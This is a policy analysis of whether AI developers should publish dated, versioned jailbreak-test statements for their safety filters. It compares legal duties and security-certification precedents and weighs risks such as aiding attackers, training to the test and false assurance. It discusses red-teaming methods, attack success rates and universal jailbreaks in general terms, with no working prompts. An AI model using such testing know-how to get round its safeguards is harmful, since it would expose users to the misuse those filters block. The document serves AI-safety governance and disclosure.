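| Update the public summary in the EU | Possibly | The developer must publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Publish a new transparency report in the states | Probably not | The filter is separate from the model, which has not changed |
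| Follow the developer's own framework | Depends on the framework | A promise to re-test or maintain the filter would be binding |
| Avoid misleading statements under state law | Arguably | The card is now wrong, but it was right when the developer published it |
| Report a critical safety incident in the states | No | Nobody has been harmed, and the model hasn't deceived its developer |
| Avoid deceptive claims under consumer law | Possibly | Customers may still rely on the card |

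EU rules are the clearest on this point. The European Commission counts versions with different safeguards as different versions of the same model, so the new filter setting probably counts as a change to that model. The developer should have completed a new risk assessment and updated the Model Report before 1 June. If the new setting had made little difference to the risk, the developer might have been able to wait until the next scheduled update, due in September.

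The Code is voluntary, so breaking it doesn't by itself lead to a fine. To impose one, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, for example by failing to reduce a systemic risk. Even if the developer complied fully, the AI Office would learn about the 12 jailbreaks, but the public might not.

None of the three state laws defines "substantially modified", the phrase that largely determines when a developer must issue a new report. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides what counts, and it could choose to count only changes to the model's weights. If it also counted material changes to the filters, it would have to issue a new report on 1 June.

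The laws prohibit making a misleading statement but don't specify whether leaving one online counts. An attorney general could argue that, because the card is in the present tense, the developer makes the claim again to every new reader. The developer could reply that everyone knows a system card describes a model at release. If the developer repeated the sentence in a July brochure, that defence would fail, and its good-faith defence would be weak because it already knew about the 12 jailbreaks.

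Now suppose the developer had written in the card, "In tests from 7 to 18 February 2028, output filter 8 at its launch setting blocked all 200 known jailbreaks we tried for chemical weapons." That statement would still be true in June, so the developer would be much less likely to break the ban. A careful reader would know to ask whether the filter had changed, but the state laws wouldn't clearly require the developer to announce the change.

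An Illinois auditor might discover it. But if the first audit finished in May 2028, the next might not finish until May 2029, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish the report. By then, customers could have relied on the old card for a year.

The EU's possible penalties are also much larger. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $3 million in total for a first violation in each state, or 0.03% of its revenue. The EU could fine it up to $300 million, a hundred times as much.

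## Arguments for and against requiring dated statements

Few laws require developers to publish their attack sets or test dates. A dated statement here means a security claim that gives at least the attack set, the system tested, the result and the test window. A duty to publish one would not oblige a developer to run tests, since a developer that had run none could comply by saying so.

### The case for a requirement

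A developer knows which attacks it tried, how long the search lasted and which filters were on, but its customers usually don't, and they can't work it out from the product.

Vague safety claims can weaken the incentive to test, because they cost less than testing. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sell similar chatbots to hospitals. Alder spends $400,000 on hiring specialists to attack its chatbot and fixes the weaknesses they find, while Birch spends nothing on testing. Both describe their chatbots as "highly resistant to jailbreaks". A hospital that can't tell the claims apart has no reason to pay more for Alder's chatbot. Alder may still test because it fears lawsuits or wants to prevent harm, but it gets little reward from its customers.

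One reply is that Alder can publish its details voluntarily. Hospitals would then treat Birch's silence as a bad sign, and eventually every developer with decent results would disclose them. This works only if buyers read and understand the details. The first developer to disclose also takes a risk, because "9 of 600 attacks succeeded" may look worse to a hurried buyer than "highly resistant".

Voluntary disclosure has not yet produced a common practice. Scores on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranged from 14 to 95, a spread that Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes to individual companies' priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. Public promises haven't always been enough either. Google released the Gemini 2.5 model card so late that British lawmakers took up the delay, citing the company's earlier commitments. However, the index covers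 much more than safeguards, and it can't show what developers would do if large customers asked for test dates.

If a developer states which attacks it tested and when, other people can check its claim. An outside tester can rerun the same attacks, and a customer who hears about a new jailbreak in August can see that a test in May didn't include it. Dates also make corrections easier, because the developer can add the August result without retracting the May statement, which is still true.

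Dated statements would make different developers' claims comparable only if the developers also ran some of the same attacks. If each developer writes its own, an attack success rate of 2% for one and 5% for another may mean only that the second used better attacks.

McCaslin and colleagues point to misleading safety claims by companies in other industries. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Such cases support outside checks more than disclosure rules, since a company willing to hide data could also invent a test date. But it is much easier to prove that a date is false than to disprove a claim that safeguards are "highly resistant".

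### Precedents from security certification

Buyers of security products have faced the same problem for decades. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, accredited laboratories test products such as firewalls and smart-card chips. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, every certificate must come with a certification report and a Security Target, which describes the security properties the laboratory evaluated. A Security Target normally also lists the threats the product should counter and assumptions about its surroundings, such as that attackers can't physically reach the machine. It therefore covers much of what a system card would need to include about its threat model and exclusions.

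Common Criteria's public list, *Certified Products*, distinguishes between builds of the same product. A June 2024 copy has separate entries for builds 16.0.4025.1 and 16.0.4105.2 of Microsoft's SQL Server 2022, with certificates issued eight months apart. Each entry also gives an expiry date.

Certificates used to have no expiry date. *Certificate validity* (2021), a rule from the scheme's development board (CCDB), explains that buyers then could not judge whether a certified product was still suitable, because attackers' knowledge may have moved on. Since June 2019, certificates have normally lasted five years, and a re-assessment against current attacks can extend them. But CCDB describes the five years as purely administrative. Technically, a certificate is valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. An expiry date on a jailbreak test would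 need the same warning that new attacks could make the result out of date sooner.

Expiry has more serious consequences under FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data). NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* keeps a newly validated module on its active list for five years, or two if the validation is interim. sec-certs' *Processing updates* shows the five-year term still in use, listing a module validated on 30 October 2026 with an end date of 29 October 2031.

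NIST also scheduled all remaining validations under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Federal agencies can use modules on that list in existing systems but not in new ones. The rule works because the US government, a very large buyer, enforces it and treats data protected by non-validated cryptography as unencrypted. A date on a system card would have no such effect unless customers or regulators acted on it.

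In SOC 2 reports, accountants assess a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. According to Kahn Litwin's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date, whereas a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. That period is commonly 12 months, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*.

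A statement that covers a period makes it harder for a developer to report only its best result. Suppose attacks on a chatbot succeed 3% of the time, and the developer runs ten rounds of 100 independent attacks. Each round has about a 5% chance of recording no successful attacks, so there is about a 39% chance that at least one of the ten will record none. If the developer had to report every round it ran in a six-month period, it couldn't publish only that one.

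Type 2 reports also include a written assertion by the company's management about whether the company has fairly described its system throughout the period, according to the Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans* (2022). A developer's managers could sign a similar assertion about which filters were active and when.

PSA Certified, a security certification scheme for chips and connected devices, may be the closest match for AI safeguards. Its certificates include the evaluation date and the exact hardware and software versions. They never expire, but PSA Certified warns that confidence in them diminishes with time and recommends that holders consider renewing them every year. It also recommends a review when a design change could affect security, and an urgent review when the developer learns of a serious vulnerability. Much the same events should lead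 to a new jailbreak test.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI models change much faster than most certified products. FAR.AI was testing Grok 4.3's successor only two weeks after testing Grok 4.3. By contrast, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module spent at least 341 days in the validation queue, including 250 waiting for a review, though this single case may not be typical. If regulators had to approve each safeguard test and took that long, they would often be approving tests of models that had already been replaced.

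Buyers also have less control over which version they use. A company that buys SQL Server can keep running the certified build, whereas a chatbot customer usually gets whichever filter the developer is using that day. Even a customer who can pin the model to a snapshot may not be able to pin the filters.

Providers of fast-changing products may also have to choose between a tested version and a safer one. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, faced this choice with encryption. Its *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) points out that providers may need to patch a vulnerability before anyone can fully test and re-validate the result. FedRAMP's *Focusing on Delivery* (2025) announced a policy that gives priority to such patches. FedRAMP generally prefers the patched version when a provider can't have software that is both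 validated and free of known vulnerabilities.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) still requires providers to document whether each module they use is validated or is an update to a validated one. The rules become mandatory in January 2027, with a grace period until June.

AI developers could use the same distinction. On the day the developer of the fictional Heron 3 replaced filter 8, it could have written, "Filter 9 is an update of filter 8, which outside specialists tested from 11 to 22 May. They have not tested filter 9." Writing this takes a minute and doesn't delay the update. A rule that made developers finish a full re-test before every filter change could be worse than no rule, because a known jailbreak would keep working until the re-test was finished.

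### Details that could help attackers

A complete statement shows attackers where to start. Heron 3's card reveals that testers used only English and that two published techniques produced all nine static successes. Even a small hint could save an attacker hours, and the developer of an open-weight model couldn't undo the damage.

Developers can reduce this risk by publishing general information and giving the specifics to an authority or another independent body.

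| Subject | Public statement | Confidential file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | General types, number of attempts and version of the attack set | The prompts and the code that generates them |
| Safeguards | Active layers and their version numbers | Thresholds and other settings |
| Known failures | How many still work and how serious they are | How each one works |
| Exclusions | Broad areas that nobody tested | Specific gaps that the developer is still fixing |
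| Dates | First and last day of each test | The full test log |

Most of the public column would tell a determined attacker little, because attackers can already read most of the sources that Timm and colleagues used for their techniques. Test dates reveal even less. An attacker who learns that testing ended on 22 May can guess that a technique from June is untested, but trying it would be quicker.

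Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive information without losing credit if its report confirms that it shared the information with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides an attestation. The public can then know that someone outside the company has seen the information.

Timm and colleagues also used tiers when they published their own attacks. The public report leaves out details that could enable misuse. Before publishing it, they gave AI companies an unredacted version so the companies could correct mistakes and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request that version.

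An attestation could mean that an institute repeated 50 of the attacks and got a similar success rate, or only that it received a file. The attestation should therefore state what the institute checked, on which version and when. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

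Disclosing what was not tested is the hardest case. Publishing that nobody tested the safeguards in Portuguese may help an attacker, but leaving it out misleads a company that plans to use the chatbot in Brazil. The developer could tell the institute immediately, test in Portuguese within 90 days and then publish the result. The risk to safeguards is a good reason to withhold instructions and some specific gaps, but not dates, versions or the number of attacks.

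### Training to the test

Once a rule names an attack set, developers have a reason to train their models against it. The reported success rate could fall almost to zero while other attacks worked as well as before. Volkswagen did something similar, though deliberately, when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

Developers already respond to the exact wording of public attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted most published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have patched the widely circulated versions. The underlying technique often still works with a reworded prompt. A fixed public list of test attacks would therefore soon become too easy to pass.

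A tester can check whether a safeguard has merely learned the public attacks by also using held-out ones, as OpenAI did for Astra. Suppose that 6% of both the public and the held-out attacks succeed at first, and that after an update 0.5% of the public attacks succeed. If the held-out rate has fallen only to 5%, most of the apparent improvement comes from learning the public attacks, but if it has fallen to 1%, most of the improvement is probably real.

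FAR.AI's software makes new attacks easy to produce. Two random samples of 1,000 from its 100 million combinations would almost never overlap, sharing an average of 0.01 combinations. Both would draw on the same 67 techniques, though, and a developer could train against those. This would be training to the test, but a chatbot that withstood every combination of the techniques would be safer against people who rely on public methods.

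Keeping attacks secret is hard because a developer can log every prompt that reaches its servers. Testers would have to replace their held-out attacks regularly or get the developer to agree not to train on them. A rule could avoid part of the problem by letting developers choose their own attacks and requiring them only to describe their choice. Developers would then have no official list to train against, but comparing them would be harder.

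### The burden on small companies

Testing has fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies. At an assumed $250 an hour, the 240 hours of specialist work on Heron 3 would cost $60,000. That would be negligible for OpenAI but a tenth of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $600,000. If the law required such work, some small developers might leave the market to the largest companies.

This is a much better argument against mandatory testing than against mandatory statements. A start-up can write "We have not tested these safeguards against deliberate attacks" for free. Describing a completed test needn't take long. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep STREAM from requiring much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. When they wrote example answers, they found a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria.

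Automated tests can also cost less than specialists. FAR.AI's averages imply that it spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol implies a larger bill, perhaps $43,000 for each. These amounts exclude the cost of building the software.

Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as the state laws on advanced AI do for most duties when a company's revenue is $500 million or less. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a ten-person company could offer the public a powerful open-weight model with no filters. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit the risk better, though someone would have to pay to measure the model's capabilities.

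Another option is to apply the rule only to companies that make security claims about their safeguards, but a developer could avoid it by making no claim. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a statement from all large developers, and from small ones only if they claim that their safeguards work.

### False assurance

A precise number can persuade buyers more than it should. A buyer who reads that none of 600 attacks succeeded may decide not to add protection, although the attacks may all have been old. Buyers may also treat the test date like the date on a food label and assume that the product is fine for a set period afterward. If the law requires the statement, they may think that a regulator has approved the safeguards.

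Older schemes try to prevent such misunderstandings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* states that a certification is not an endorsement or a warranty, and the same page carries bulletins about new vulnerabilities. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a report on a service company's controls doesn't relieve the customer of responsibility for risk.

Disclaimers probably help only a little, because many buyers won't read them. Putting the limits in the same sentence as the result would work better, for instance "None of 600 published attacks succeeded in May; we did not test adaptive attacks." A buyer would be less likely to overrate this than "highly resistant", which includes no limits. The danger of false assurance is therefore mainly a reason to require that statements include exclusions and known failures along with favorable results.

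The statement should also identify who checked it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. For now, readers have to trust the company for part of any statement about its internal tests.

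### Continuous testing instead of documents

Some critics would rather have fewer documents and more tests. The seller writes the system card, and the product may have changed since. Brundage and colleagues call for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", with automated monitoring of fast-changing parts and further reviews after major changes. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model release. Buyers who could look up last week's attack success rate might reasonably ignore an older system card.

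Last week's rate would be more useful to many buyers. But outside tests can't show what the developer tried before release, and they may miss products that only vetted customers can use, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. Account bans are another problem, because a tester's account looks much like a criminal's. The developer can either ban the account, which stops the test, or exempt it, which leaves one of the safeguards untested.

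Small changes are also hard to detect from outside. When Heron 3's new filter raised the success rate in the developer's test from 1.5% to 2.5%, the developer knew when to test because it had made the change. Suppose those were the true rates, and an outside group tested 600 new prompts before the change and another 600 after it. The group would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding one, it would need about 3,100 prompts in each round.

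If the developer publicly announced the filter change, the group would know when to run a larger test. Outside tests would show whether the developer's figures were roughly right. Continuous testing would therefore replace some of what a system card does, but it would work better if developers also published versions and dates.

### Four designs

A government could leave disclosure to voluntary norms, require a minimum level of public disclosure, require full disclosure to a regulator with a public summary, or arrange independent tests and publish the results.

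| Design | What the public would learn | Main costs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary norms | Whatever each developer chose to publish | Little for developers, but buyers have to ask for missing details | A developer with poor results can stay vague |
| Mandatory public minimum | Attack types, versions, results and test dates from every developer covered | Writing, legal review, updates and enforcement | Nobody necessarily checks the figures |
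| Full disclosure to a regulator | A summary, perhaps with an attestation | Longer reports, secure storage and expert staff at the regulator | The public depends on the regulator to notice problems and act |
| Independent testing | Recent success rates for products the testers can reach | Computing, specialists and a steady supply of new attacks | It misses tests before release and some private products |

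The designs would have had different results for Heron 3. Under voluntary norms, customers might never have heard about the July filter change or the universal jailbreak in August. Under a public minimum with a ten-day deadline for updates, they would have learned about both that summer. A regulator with full access could have read the jailbreak and asked why six specialists had missed it, but customers might have seen only a line in a summary. Independent testers might have found the jailbreak before August, but only if they had thought of something similar.

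The public minimum should add little cost, because developers would mostly be publishing facts they already have. The regulator's file would cost more but could include details too dangerous to publish. Of the four designs, only independent testing would routinely produce new evidence about whether the safeguards work. The designs can also be combined. For example, the EU's Code of Practice already comes close to full disclosure to a regulator, and adding test dates to its public summaries would cost developers almost nothing.

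### Evidence that would separate the designs

The case for voluntary norms would be much stronger if developers began dating their claims without a law. Each year, researchers could measure the share of new system cards that give a snapshot and test window for each security claim. If that share rose from 10% to 80% in two years, a legal minimum would add little. If it stayed near 10%, that would suggest that norms alone don't work.

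The effect of a law would be harder to measure because there are few large developers and most publish one model card for the whole world, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could instead compare items within the same cards. If a law required cards to report test dates but not the hours attackers spent, and only the dates became more common, the law would probably be the reason.

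An experiment could show whether dated statements help attackers. Two groups of red-teamers would attack the same system, one with the full public statement and the other with only the words "highly resistant". If the statement halved the average time to find a universal jailbreak, the researchers would need about 65 successful searches in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any minute of a search. At up to seven hours a search, the experiment would take no more than about 460 hours of work. If the statement did help, developers could move the items most useful to attackers to the confidential file.

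A similar experiment could test for false assurance. Researchers could show each corporate buyer a vague claim, a dated claim, or a dated claim with exclusions, then tell them about a newer jailbreak and ask whether they would add a filter. There seems to be no published study of this kind on AI safeguards.

The choice between documents and independent tests depends partly on how often developers' figures are right. An institute could check this by picking 30 published claims at random, getting access to the original snapshots and filters, and repeating the attacks. If nearly all the results matched, a public minimum might be enough, and testers could spend their money on new attacks. If ten were badly wrong, a law that required statements but no checks would mostly make the claims more precise without correcting them.
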